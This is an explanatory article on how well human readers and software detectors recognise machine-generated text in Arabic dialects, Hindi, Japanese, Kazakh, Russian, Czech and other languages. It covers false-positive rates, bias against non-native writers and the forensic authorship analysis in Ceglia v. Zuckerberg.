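Two thirds of the tweets were machine-generated, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 66.7%. The reader gave that answer for only about 40% of them and scored 50.1% overall, about the same as flipping a coin.

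The 81.3% for human Gulf tweets suggests at first that the reader knew Gulf Arabic well. But the reader also called 71.3% of the machine's Gulf tweets human. For the Gulf tweets, the FPR is 100% − 81.3%, or 18.7%, and for the Egyptian tweets it is 48.0%. The calculation from the first section then gives:

Egyptian: d′ = z(56.0%) − z(48.0%) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and c = −(0.15 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.05

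Gulf: d′ = z(28.7%) − z(18.7%) = −0.56 + 0.89 = 0.33, and c = −(−0.56 − 0.89) / 2 = 0.73

The reader could barely tell machine tweets from human ones in either dialect. With about 75 human and 150 machine tweets per dialect, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.2, so neither value is reliably different from zero. The reader was much more inclined to answer "human" when a tweet was in Gulf Arabic. The gap between the two values of c is almost six times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

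The formulas can't show why. The reader may have demanded more evidence before calling a Gulf tweet machine-generated, or all the Gulf tweets, whoever wrote them, may have seemed more human while the threshold stayed the same. Either may have happened because the reader didn't speak Gulf Arabic and took any unfamiliar expression for local usage. Someone from Kuwait might have noticed something unnatural in the same tweet, but nobody tested that.

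In Levantine, the reader was fairly good at spotting Qwen2's tweets (d′ = 0.72) but systematically wrong about GPT-4o's (d′ = −0.55), taking 85% of them for human compared with 69% of the tweets that people had written. The Levantine row averages the two models, which hides this difference and makes the reader look simply unable to recognize machine text. Qwen2 sometimes mixed dialects or inserted words from other languages, mistakes that a reader can notice without knowing the dialect well.

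Readers who can't tell human and machine text apart often answer "human". In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), people correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a text 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. With GPT-3, they answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although GPT-3 had written half of the texts. That corresponds to a d′ of 0 and a c of about 0.43, the same threshold as for the Levantine tweets.

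Being a native Arabic speaker is a weak predictor of how an expert will judge a Gulf tweet. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, note that researchers commonly assign dialect texts at random to native Arabic speakers. Keleg and colleagues expect strongly dialectal sentences to be harder to label, especially for people who don't speak that dialect.

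Choosing an expert by dialect is also harder than it sounds, because many sentences are valid in several dialects. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) reports a study in which 33 people from 11 Arab countries judged whether 978 dialect sentences were valid in their own country's variety. More than 56% of the sentences were valid in more than one regional dialect. A tweet that seems to mix Gulf and Levantine Arabic may consist of words that both share, so a reader who calls the mixture a machine's mistake can easily be wrong.

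Models may still leave traces in a dialect that its speakers would notice. *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that models recognize the right reply in a conversation about Emirati life more easily than they produce it in Emirati, a Gulf dialect. Only someone who knows how Emiratis talk could use such traces to judge whether a text is machine generated.

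### Hindi: more agreement on fluency than on origin

A Hindi study allows a direct comparison between judging language and judging authorship. For *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), Agrahari, Kumar and Singh assembled about a million Hindi texts for testing detectors. Four native speakers independently judged 800 of the texts to check the collection's quality. Two were graduate students in computer science who had worked on Hindi language technology, and the other two specialized in Hindi linguistics.

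| Question | Answer scale | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text fluent? | Three levels | 0.719 | 0.769 |
| Did a person or a model write it? | Two options | 0.543 | 0.671 |
| Is it coherent? | Two options | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| Is it factually accurate? | Five levels | 0.543 | 0.776 |

The four Hindi speakers agreed more about whether a text was good Hindi than about whether a machine had written it. All four were fluent, so this is what we would expect if judging origin takes more than fluency. They agreed even less about coherence, which weakens the case for treating loose connections between ideas as a sign of ChatGPT, as some of the applied linguists did.

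The gap in agreement between fluency and origin is 0.18 by Fleiss' kappa but only 0.10 by Krippendorff's alpha, so it may be smaller than the kappas suggest. When every judge answers a two-option question about every text, the two statistics should be almost identical, and with 3,200 answers they would differ only in the fourth decimal place. Here they are 0.543 and 0.671, so either some answers are missing or one of the figures is wrong.

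If the judges gave each answer half the time, a kappa of 0.54 would mean that two judges agreed on about 77% of the texts. But only one in twelve texts in the collection is human-written. If the 800 texts had the same mixture and the judges gave their answers in that proportion, the same kappa would mean that two judges agreed on about 93%.

The human texts are also much shorter, averaging 29 words, barely more than one sentence, while the models' averages range from 115 to 773 words. A judge who noticed this could have done well by using length alone. The moderate agreement suggests that at least some of the four judges didn't use length, and a single sentence offers little other evidence.

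Agrahari and colleagues also removed bullet points and any sentences that weren't in Hindi. Their four judges therefore lacked a clue available to the Hindi reader in the nine-language study, where English passages were one sign that Hindi news was machine-generated.

### Fluent readers without practice

The Hindi judges and the 19 readers in the nine-language study knew their language well, and most were also familiar with language models. A Japanese survey did not select its participants for either kind of knowledge. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 403 members of an online panel, whose average age was 48. Each participant read eight public comments on government policy, one written by a person and seven by different models, and rated each on a seven-point scale from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely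 human-like", with "neither" in the middle.

The paper's text gives 31.5% as the share of readers who recognized the human comment, but that is the share who mistook the comment by Claude 3.5 for a person's. According to the paper's table, 182 of the 403 readers (45.2%) recognized the human comment, 47.9% called it AI, and 6.9% chose "neither". The readers therefore did better than the text reports, but they still couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart. On average, they called the machine comments AI 44.1% of the time, slightly less often than the human comment, which gives a d′ of about −0.1.

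Readers most often took the comments by OpenAI's o1 (59.3% of readers) and Microsoft Copilot (55.1%) for human writing, ahead of the comment a person wrote. The survey included only one human comment, so its score may reflect that comment more than how Japanese readers see human writing. Zaitsu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also chose the shortest comment from each source to reduce the burden on readers.

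The comments did contain evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote them. In another part of the study, software classified 99.8% of 100 human and 350 machine comments correctly by counting function words, pairs of word types and phrase patterns. The readers mostly explained their verdicts by wording, sentence endings, conjunctions and punctuation, so they may have looked at related features without knowing whether those features indicated human or machine writing.

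An experiment by Guo and colleagues from early 2023, which Wang and colleagues summarize, most clearly distinguishes fluency from experience with language models. Eight frequent users of the models and nine people who had rarely or never used one, all native speakers of Chinese but not of English, judged whether answers in both languages came from people or from GPT-3.5. The frequent users were right about 93% of the time in Chinese and 90% in English, while the novices were right 54% and 48% of the time. The frequent users therefore did far better in English than the novices did in Chinese, their native language.

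This fits the English-language study with the panel of five frequent chatbot users, in which the readers who failed were also native speakers. But experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a 2024 experiment that Wang and colleagues also summarize, six language model experts who were not native speakers judged English answers from Reddit, and their individual accuracy ranged from 41% to 94%.

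### What a fluent reader has to know

Readers who know a language can notice when a sentence is wrong. The Japanese readers in the nine-language study spotted a machine-written article that said, in effect, "This four has shocked the entire UK". Such mistakes are rare in languages that models write well, and people make mistakes too, so fluency helps most in languages that models write poorly.

A reader also has to know the dialect or register, the kind of language that suits an occasion. Japanese news uses a plain style, but the models often wrote articles in a polite one. Each sentence was correct Japanese, so only someone who knew the conventions of news would find the article strange. The Hindi reader noticed that human journalists used idioms and Urdu words that the machine left out. A newspaper editor with no training in linguistics would probably catch both signs, while a linguist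 who reads mainly academic prose might miss them.

Readers who have experience with models know which oddities to expect in machine text. The Kazakh readers learned that GPT-4o often ended sentences with *bolyp tabylady*, a formal phrase that means roughly "is", and that it tended to flatter its subjects. The phrase is correct Kazakh and proper in an encyclopedia, but GPT-4o used it so often that it became a clue. A native speaker who had never read GPT-4o's Kazakh would have had no reason to find the phrase suspicious.

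General knowledge can also help readers recognize machine-generated text. GPT-4o once attributed Stephen King's novel *It* to a prominent Kazakh author and invented a plot. A reader who knows the novel would notice the error immediately, even with weak Kazakh. But to judge whether a machine wrote the paragraph, the reader also needs to know whether people who write for Kazakh Wikipedia make such mistakes.

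### "It reads like a translation"

Native speakers often say that a machine-generated text reads like a translation. That can be true and still be poor evidence of machine authorship if human texts in the same language and genre often read that way too.

Two experts can agree that a text sounds translated and still disagree about whether a machine wrote it, if one mostly reads original journalism and the other mostly reads translated web pages. For example, if 40% of a model's texts in some language sound translated and 4% of human texts on the web do, the impression has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a reader who starts from even odds should be 91% sure that a machine wrote the text. In another language, volunteers and companies may have translated so many websites from English or Russian that 32% of human texts sound translated. The ratio is then 1.25, and the same reader should be only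 56% sure.

In Italian, the model's sparing use of the passive, an English habit, stood out against local crime reports that Italians had written in Italian. GPT-4o's short sentences also stood out in Vietnamese news, because Vietnamese journalists usually write long ones. In the Japanese test, however, the human articles came from the BBC, which does most of its reporting in English, so some were probably translations. That would make a foreign tone a less useful clue and may be one reason the Japanese test was difficult.

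Whether English words suggest a human or a machine author varies between languages, and even within Arabic. In the Arabic news articles, scattered English terms suggested a human journalist, because GPT-4o kept its articles entirely in Arabic. In the Hindi news and the Chinese essays, English passages suggested a machine, so a reader who applied that rule to the Arabic news would have mistaken the journalists' articles for machine-generated text. In the Arabic dialect tweets, foreign words were typical of Qwen2.

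Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of Russian, treats human translations as among the kinds of writing most exposed to false accusations of being machine generated. Kirichenko also cites a test in which software recognized free machine writing in Russian with 99% accuracy but machine translation with only 62%. Someone who translates a Russian article by hand may keep the original's sentence structure, just as a model does. A reader who notices that structure can tell that the text was translated, but not whether a person or a model translated it.

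## Kazakh: detectors used on a language they were not tested on

The two Kazakh readers in the nine-language study correctly identified the human text in 79.7% of pairs, but few schools could hire readers like them. Schools might use software instead because it can score thousands of essays a day, but a detector's error rates hold only for the kind of text it was tested on. Until October 2026, nobody had published how often publicly downloadable detectors flag Kazakh text shown to predate ChatGPT. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) measured five of these detectors and found that one flagged 81.4% of human passages.

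Most of the big commercial vendors don't advertise Kazakh detection. Turnitin's AI detection covers seven languages and returns no report for a text in any other. GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram don't list Kazakh either. Ozaman doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that developers have had very little Kazakh text of known origin to train and test on. One vendor that Kazakh universities use does advertise Kazakh detection, with false positives "reduced to 1%". Ozaman didn't test that product, which has no free API.

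The main earlier test that included Kazakh was a 2025 competition for teams that build detectors, described in Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*. The organizers' own multilingual detector scored 95.2% on data like its training data and 74.7% on the final test, where 6 of the 15 languages, including Kazakh, were new to it. Their English detector fell by about as much, from 96.2% to 74.9%, so new genres and newer language models, rather than new languages, probably explain much of the drop.

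### Passages from before ChatGPT

Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages and required evidence that each existed before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The encyclopedia passages come from a May 2022 copy of Kazakh Wikipedia. The news passages, and the student reports and essays from 68 educational websites, come from pages that a web archive had captured before the release date. The remaining web text comes from a 2018 collection. Each passage is 120 to 320 words long, and no two come from the same page.

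Eight language models, two of them (KazLLM and Sherkala) adapted to Kazakh, wrote 3,363 passages. They worked from a title or opening clause, or continued the first 50 or so words of a human passage. Another 2,234 passages are harder to classify. Most join a human opening to a machine continuation, and the rest are human texts that a model polished, machine translations from Russian, and machine texts that a second model rewrote to seem human.

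Before testing, Ozaman removed marks that would trivially reveal a passage's source. One model, gpt-oss-120b, put a non-breaking hyphen in 41.7% of its outputs, and none of the human passages contained one. A detector could have relied on that hyphen without learning anything about Kazakh.

### Five detectors that anyone can download

All five public detectors were trained on English text. The table shows their results on Kazakh at their default thresholds. The true positive rates combine text from all eight language models.

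| Detector | Human passages flagged (FPR) | Student reports and essays flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine passages flagged (TPR) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 35.7% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 1.6 |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| TMR | 81.4% | 70.4% | 14.2% | 55.2% | 0.7 |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 67.8% | 1.1 |

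TMR flagged human passages more often than machine passages, so its flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. HC3 flagged nothing, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that it had no false positives on this test. If two teachers checked an essay that a student wrote without AI, one using TMR and the other HC3, they would get opposite verdicts about 70% of the time.

Ozaman then asked what Fakespot's flags would be worth if 5% of submissions were machine-written. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 would be by machines and 950 by people:

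machine texts flagged: 50 × 35.7% ≈ 18

human texts flagged: 950 × 25.5% ≈ 242

share of flags that fall on honest writers: 242 / (242 + 18) ≈ 93%

The same calculation for TMR shows that 97% of its flags would be wrong. A teacher who flagged submissions at random would be wrong 95% of the time, so Fakespot is barely better than chance and TMR is worse. These figures assume that 5% of submissions are machine-written. A higher share would make the flags more reliable, but it would have to exceed about 42% before a Fakespot flag was more likely right than wrong.

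### Moving the threshold

A detector that gives all Kazakh text high scores can still be useful if it gives machine text the highest, because raising its threshold will fix the problem. This adjustment, called calibration, needs a sample of known human writing. Ozaman set aside 391 human passages on topics that the Kazakh-trained detectors were not trained on, set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of them, and then applied that threshold to new passages.

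Calibration didn't fix the five English-trained detectors. At the new thresholds, none caught more than 1.3% of machine text, and four flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of the new human passages. These detectors had almost no sensitivity (d′) on Kazakh, which changing the threshold can't improve.

Ozaman's own Kazakh detectors had the opposite problem. One of them is mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model that Ozaman trained further on human-written and machine-generated Kazakh text. Given one machine text and one human text, it scored the machine text higher 99.8% of the time, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages as machine-generated. The calibrated threshold cut that to 0.8%, and the detector still caught 98.8% of text by the models in its training data.

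Even a calibrated false positive rate is uncertain. One percent of 391 passages is about four, so the threshold depends on a handful of unusually machine-like human texts. Ozaman estimates that a threshold set this way for a 1% rate has a true rate between 0.4% and 2.6%. None of the 391 passages was a student essay. An advertised rate of 1% means little unless the vendor has a large sample of essays that students certainly wrote themselves.

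Some detectors need no training on labeled text because they score a text by how predictable it is to an existing language model. When calibrated on Kazakh, these detectors wrongly flagged about 1% of human text but missed most machine text. The best, Binoculars, caught 50.3% of it with Google's Gemma 4 as the scoring model and 1.3% with Alibaba's Qwen3.

mDeBERTa also struggled with the two Kazakh-adapted models. It caught at least 96.8% of the text by each of the global models but only 47.1% of KazLLM's and 62.7% of Sherkala's. Both are small models built on the same version of Meta's Llama, so their size or origin may matter more than their Kazakh training.

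### Short excerpts and a second alphabet

mDeBERTa flagged short human texts as machine-generated more often than long ones, although short texts contain less evidence. At the default threshold, it flagged 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words, compared with 7.6% at full length. Ozaman attributes part of this to the training data, from which the detector learned to associate short texts with machines. The models that generated the machine passages usually wrote less than the prompts requested, and 18.5% of their passages were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. When Ozaman added text from KazLLM and Sherkala to the training data, the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged rose to 82.2%, because Sherkala writes the shortest texts.

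The calibrated threshold lowered the rate for 50-word excerpts to 1.0%, but the detector then caught 67.5% of 50-word machine excerpts, compared with 99.5% before. A teacher who pastes one paragraph into a detector therefore can't rely on error rates measured on whole essays.

Kazakhstan writes Kazakh in Cyrillic but is officially moving to a Latin-based alphabet. When Ozaman converted passages to the 2021 version of that alphabet, mDeBERTa caught none of the machine text. Of 20 detectors tested this way, 17 caught at most 0.5%, and the other three caught more only by also flagging 15% to 85% of the human text. Replacing just a tenth of the eligible Cyrillic letters in each text with identical-looking Latin ones cut the share of machine text that mDeBERTa caught from 99.0% to 63.3%. Such letters don't prove that a student cheated, since 5.2% of the human passages contain them too.

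In both cases, converting the text back to ordinary Cyrillic before scoring it raised the share of machine text caught to 99.0%. But the Latin test used automatic conversion, which software can reverse almost perfectly. Text that people type in Latin letters with informal spellings may be harder to convert back.

### The detector that Ozaman released

Ozaman combined these remedies into a detector called AINA-KK-Det. It converts the script, scores the text with both mDeBERTa and Binoculars, and flags it if either score passes its threshold for texts of that length. On the test passages it flagged 0.9% of human texts. It caught 85.2% of texts by the models used in its training, 92.9% by two Gemma models not used in training, and 61.3% by the Kazakh-adapted models. If 5% of texts were machine generated, 82.9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 6.9% of Fakespot's.

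These figures are probably somewhat too good, as Ozaman acknowledges. Ozaman had developed the training methods on earlier versions of the benchmark that contained the same human test passages, and chose this combination of detectors after comparing several on the test data. On the separate passages that no version had trained on, the detector flagged 1.5% of human texts and caught 89.0% of texts by familiar models. At these rates, about three in four flags would be correct with the same base rate. Ozaman advises treating a flag as a reason to talk to the student and never as proof.

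The calibrated mDeBERTa flagged 82.5% of the passages in which a model continued a human opening, but only 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished and 7.9% of machine translations from Russian. The unflagged polished texts and translations are errors only if the examiner counts such text as machine generated.

### Are the human passages really human?

Ozaman, a native speaker, also checked the benchmark by reading samples and judging whether each passage was a valid example of its class, with the class visible. In the first sample, 39 of 52 human passages and 32 of 48 machine passages passed. Ozaman removed the passages that failed, built filters for the same faults and drew a fresh sample. Only 33 of its 52 human passages passed. Of the 19 that failed, twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two contained website boilerplate or Russian. Among the student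 reports and essays, 6 of 13 passed.

The five passages that read like translations are the hardest to classify, because a date before ChatGPT doesn't rule out older translation software. Someone may have run a Russian page through a translation program in 2018 and posted the result, which would mean software worded the "human" passage. But a person may equally have translated it badly by hand, and it's impossible to tell which from the text alone.

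A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 100 of the passages that Ozaman had judged, with Ozaman's instructions and the same visible classes. The two gave the same answer on 79, for a kappa of 0.41. These figures fit the first sample. Ozaman rejected 29 passages and Claude 16, so only 12 were rejected by both. Much of the gap in rejections may come from the threshold, since Claude's instructions told it to accept a passage when unsure. The gap was also wider for machine passages, of which Claude accepted 43 and Ozaman 32, than for human passages, of which Claude accepted 41 and Ozaman 39.

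This kappa measures agreement about whether a passage is usable, not who wrote it, but it affects how far the error rates can be trusted. The main result about the public detectors holds, because Fakespot flagged 9 of the 33 passages that passed the second check and TMR flagged 28, about the same shares as for the whole collection. A claimed error rate of 0.9% is less secure, because if even one "human" passage in a hundred is really old machine translation, a detector that correctly flags it is counted as wrong.

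### Near-perfect scores in Hausa and Urdu

Researchers report much better results for other languages with few digital resources. In *Who Wrote This? Identifying Machine vs Human-Generated Text in Hausa*, Sani, Soy and colleagues (2025) report a score of 99.23% in Hausa, which more than 100 million people speak, mostly in Nigeria and Niger. They took 2,586 articles from seven news outlets and had one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write an article of similar length for each headline. They trained four language models adapted to African languages to tell the outlets' articles from Gemini's.

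The four accuracies Sani and colleagues report are all consistent with a test set of 518 articles, a tenth of the collection, on which the best detector made four mistakes. The test articles came from the same seven outlets and the same Gemini model as the training articles, so the detector was not tested on student essays, text from other models, or newspapers it had not seen. Sani and colleagues list the single genre and single model as limitations. They give no false positive rate, but it would be about 1.5% if all four mistakes were human articles and 0% if none were.

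Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, reached 91.26% in Urdu with 1,800 human texts and 1,800 machine versions. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Kimi produced the texts labelled "machine" by rephrasing the human ones.

The Urdu test has a more serious flaw. Ammar and colleagues cut any text longer than 450 characters into overlapping pieces before dividing the 7,667 pieces into training and test sets. The two sets could therefore contain pieces of the same article, and even some of the same sentences. A detector can do well on such a test by recognizing an article it has already seen. Ozaman avoided this by assigning whole groups of related topics to either training or testing.

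Ozaman's results also show that it can be easy to score well on a benchmark. A simple formula based on 23 surface measurements, such as punctuation, digits and the spread of sentence lengths, ranked machine text above human text 97.9% of the time. But the human passages were excerpts from published pages and the machine passages were complete short compositions, so the formula was partly measuring that difference. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) found across many data sets that choices researchers often overlook affect how good a detector appears.

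### What a Russian score responds to

Kirichenko tested the effect of such choices using 1,882 Russian documents, of which 803 were human texts published before 2022. The first experiment varied only the wording of the instructions. Four models each wrote texts for 45 tasks, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko scored the results with an index of stylistic features, a trained classifier, a measure of how predictable the text was, and a language model acting as judge.

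The index, the classifier and the predictability measure all rated the texts from the second brief as less machine-like, but the judge rated them as more so. None of the four differences is easily explained by chance, but they are small. The judge's average rose by about half a point out of 100, while its scores for one text typically varied by almost five points between runs. Kirichenko also computed the classifier's result on only one of the three genres. When Kirichenko left out the index's formatting features, it rated the texts from the second brief as more machine-like, so even one procedure can support either conclusion about the same texts.

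Kirichenko trained a classifier using only the website or model each document came from, not its words. In the typical test, it ranked every machine document above every human one, slightly better than a classifier that used 22 features of style. This was possible because no source in the collection supplied both kinds of text. When a website was missing from the training data, the classifier typically flagged all of its human documents as machine-generated. When a Hausa detector is trained to separate seven news sites from one Gemini model, we can't tell from a high score whether it has learned the difference between human and machine Hausa or the layout of seven websites.

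Kirichenko reversed a detector's verdict on one machine-written document by removing the marks for bold type. All 14,485 characters of the processed text stayed the same, but the software that prepared the document had treated the bold lines as headings and now counted them as prose. Six versions of the classifier had each put the probability of machine authorship at 97% or more, and after the change they put it between 3% and 23%. Two examiners who save the same document in different formats could therefore get opposite results from one detector.

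The false positive rate also varied by genre, with a median of 6.6% for scientific texts and 1.3% for news. When the classifier had no web marketing pages in its training data, it flagged 31% of the human texts in that test. Kirichenko argues that strict rules about form make detectors more likely to classify human writing as machine generated. However, every scientific text in the collection was formal, so the effects of genre and formality can't be separated.

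### Writers working in a second language

The most familiar complaint about detectors concerns people who write in English as a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays by non-native writers and found an average false positive rate of 61%. The same detectors averaged about 5% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

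Of the 91 essays by non-native writers, 89 (98%) were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, but only 18 (20%) were flagged by all seven. Those 18 were more predictable to a language model than the others. Liang and colleagues suggest that a limited vocabulary makes a learner's next word easier to guess, and that detectors treat this predictability as a sign of machine text.

Researchers disagree about whether this bias is built into detection. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors, like untrained ones, mostly respond to how typical a text is. If some groups write more typical prose, the bias is part of the quantity the detector uses to decide, so nobody can remove the bias without removing that quantity too. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) takes a more favorable view of carefully developed detectors and notes that the 2023 data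 set was small.

A Czech study is the most direct test of the explanation. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured predictability by the average surprise of each token (a word or part of a word), given the ones before it:

surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | tokens before it)

Essays by non-native writers of Czech averaged 3.48 and those by native schoolchildren 3.19, so the non-native essays were harder to predict. The order was reversed in Liang and colleagues' English essays, where non-native writers averaged 2.50 and Americans 2.99. Al Ali and colleagues explain that learners use fewer different words, which makes a text easier to predict, but also make mistakes, which makes it harder. Czech words change their endings so often that learners have many more chances to make mistakes.

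They then tested three detectors and found no consistent bias against non-native writers. Plagramme, the commercial one, flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones. Among advanced writers, it flagged none of the 29 non-native essays and one of the 29 native ones. The result for advanced writers is weak evidence, because a detector with a true flag rate of up to about 10% could still flag none of 29 essays.

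Another detector, a Czech language model that the team had trained on newspapers and books, was similarly unreliable for native and non-native writers. Its improved version wrongly flagged 76% of the advanced non-native essays and 66% of those by native writers aged 16 to 18. An earlier version had seemed to favor native schoolchildren, until the team found that their essays contained invisible non-breaking spaces. Without these characters, the detector's accuracy on those essays fell from 71.6% to 42.4%, below its accuracy on the non-native essays.

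The detectors' scores were only weakly related to predictability, which suggests they don't measure only typicality. But the absence of bias in Czech doesn't show that English detectors are unbiased. Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the 2023 English essays, and it flagged 23.1% of the non-native ones and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement on 61%, but it would still mean wrongly suspecting 21 of the 91 non-native students.

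*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on English. The researchers tested 16 detectors on student essays for bias by gender, race or ethnicity, economic status, and whether the writer was still learning English. Pindrop, the company behind the study, reports that most detectors flagged learners' essays more often than native speakers', usually by a small margin, and that no detector was uniformly fair or unfair. Human judges did poorly at recognizing machine text but showed no significant bias on any of the four attributes.

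Nobody has yet measured this bias in Kazakh. Ozaman's passages come from public websites that rarely record an author's first language, and it leaves supervised writing sessions with native and second-language writers to later work. Kazakh builds words with long chains of endings, so learners' mistakes may make their essays harder to predict, as in Czech. A Russian speaker who writes careful, simple Kazakh with few mistakes might be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one who makes many.

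## Ceglia v. Zuckerberg: how forensic linguists attribute disputed emails

Forensic linguists apply the study of language to legal questions. Unlike a detector, which compares a text with machine writing in general, they usually compare it with one person's known writing. They did this long before ChatGPT and disagreed about how much weight the results deserved. One of their best-documented disagreements arose from a lawsuit over the ownership of Facebook.

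In 2003 Paul Ceglia, a businessman from Wellsville, New York, paid Mark Zuckerberg, then a Harvard student, to work on a website called StreetFax. In June 2010 Ceglia sued for 84% of Facebook. As Claire Hardaker recounts in Lancaster University's *Case notes* (2018), he produced a contract that gave him half of a project called "The Face Book", plus 1% for each day the site was late, and emails in which Zuckerberg seemed to discuss the deal. Zuckerberg agreed that he had worked on StreetFax but swore that the contract and the emails were forgeries.

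An examiner would normally check an email's routing data against the records of the servers that carried it. Ceglia said he had saved the emails by pasting them into Word files, which don't keep that data. Facebook's lawyers hired Gerald McMenamin, an emeritus professor of linguistics at California State University, Fresno, to judge from the language whether Zuckerberg had written them.

### Eleven style markers

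McMenamin relied on the idea of an idiolect, which is one person's own version of a language. English often has several ways to write the same thing, such as "cannot" and "can not", and most people settle into one without thinking about it. A style marker is a habit like this that an analyst can find in a text. In the *Declaration of Gerald R. McMenamin* (2011), he argues that every writer combines these habits in a unique way, although many people share any single habit.

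He compared 11 excerpts from Ceglia's complaint with 35 emails that Zuckerberg was known to have sent to Ceglia and related parties in the same period. Of the 11 markers he reported on, nine differed between the two sets and two were similar. The table gives ten of the markers, with the counts that Hardaker took from the report.

| Marker | 35 known emails | 11 disputed excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Apostrophes | Always correct | Missing four times |
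| Ellipses | No spaces | One with spaces between the dots, one after a space |
| "Backend" | One word | Two words, once |
| "Cannot" | One word | Two words, several times |
| "Internet" | Capitalized twice | Lower case once |
| Run-on sentences | None | At least nine |
| Opening words | "Okay", "Anyhow", "But" | "Further", "Additionally", "Thus" |
| Comma after an if-clause | 13 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| "Sorry" as an opening (similar) | Four times | Once |
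| "Thanks!" as an ending (similar) | Yes | Yes |

The ninth difference was the use of pronouns that stand far from the noun they refer to or could refer to several.

One disputed email, dated February 6, 2004, contains five of the markers. It opens with "Sorry", as four of Zuckerberg's known emails do. But the writer twice types "sites" for "site's", splits "cannot", runs sentences together and omits the comma after a 20-word if-clause. The apostrophes in "it's", "don't" and "wouldn't" are correct, so the writer's use of apostrophes is inconsistent even within this short message.

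### What McMenamin concluded

In McMenamin's formal opinion, it was "probable that Mr. Zuckerberg is not the author" of the disputed writings. He worded his view differently elsewhere in the report. In a passage Hardaker quotes, he concluded that the differences "constitute evidence" against Zuckerberg's authorship, and in another he wrote that it would be "improbable to find a single writer" who showed both sets of markers.

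These sentences make different claims. The opinion gives a probability that Zuckerberg was the author, which depends on everything else known about the case. The claim that the differences are evidence is much weaker, since it would be true even if they barely changed the odds. The claim about a single writer concerns the probability of the differences if Zuckerberg had written both sets, which is half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is the probability of the same differences if somebody else had written the excerpts. To get from the ratio to the opinion, McMenamin would have needed the odds that Zuckerberg was the author before anyone looked at the language.

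### How the case ended

Facebook's lawyers filed McMenamin's declaration to support a request for early access to Ceglia's evidence. The court granted it and ordered Ceglia to hand over his computers and disks. The *Declaration of Alexander H. Southwell* (2012), by one of the lawyers, summarizes what the examiners found. None of the emails existed as an email file, and someone had backdated the Word documents that contained them. All the emails dated between late October 2003 and early April 2004 carried the time stamp for Eastern Daylight Time, which was not in effect then. The examiners also found a signed StreetFax contract that didn't mention Facebook.

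When Facebook asked the court to dismiss the case, its lawyers submitted six expert reports, none of them by a linguist. One covered the digital evidence, and five covered ink, paper, type and handwriting.

Ceglia still maintained that everything was genuine. In the *Plaintiff's Objection to the Report and Recommendation of the Magistrate Judge* (2013), his side cited a lie detector test and its own document experts, and argued that a jury should decide. The district court dismissed the suit as a fraud in March 2014. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg Holder* (2015), citing the contract's ink, fonts, toner, paper and handwriting but no analysis of style. The case ended in January 2016, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in a one-line order, *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg* (2016).

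According to Fortune (2018), the judge in Buffalo also ruled that Ceglia had fabricated the emails. Ceglia denied wrongdoing. He fled in March 2015 while awaiting trial on criminal fraud charges, and police arrested him in Ecuador in 2018. The country's president then refused to extradite him, according to Engadget's *Ecuadorian President blocks extradition of alleged Facebook fraudster* (2019).

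McMenamin was therefore almost certainly right, and the evidence for that is independent of his analysis of punctuation. Such confirmation is unusual in an authorship dispute, but it is weak support for his method, because an analyst who answered "not the author" in every case would also have been right here.

### The linguists who objected

In July 2011, long before the case ended, Ronald Butters, the outgoing president of the International Association of Forensic Linguists, publicly questioned whether such slender evidence could support McMenamin's opinion. Much of the argument took place in *High-stakes forensic linguistics* (2011), a Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, and in the comments under it. Butters asked whether noting "this or that superficial textual feature" counts as science. He thought the field needed standards of reliability and that McMenamin's report would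 not meet them, but he didn't argue that Zuckerberg had written the emails or that authorship analysis is impossible. Butters and McMenamin could look at the same nine differences and disagree about how much evidence a linguist needs before saying "probable".

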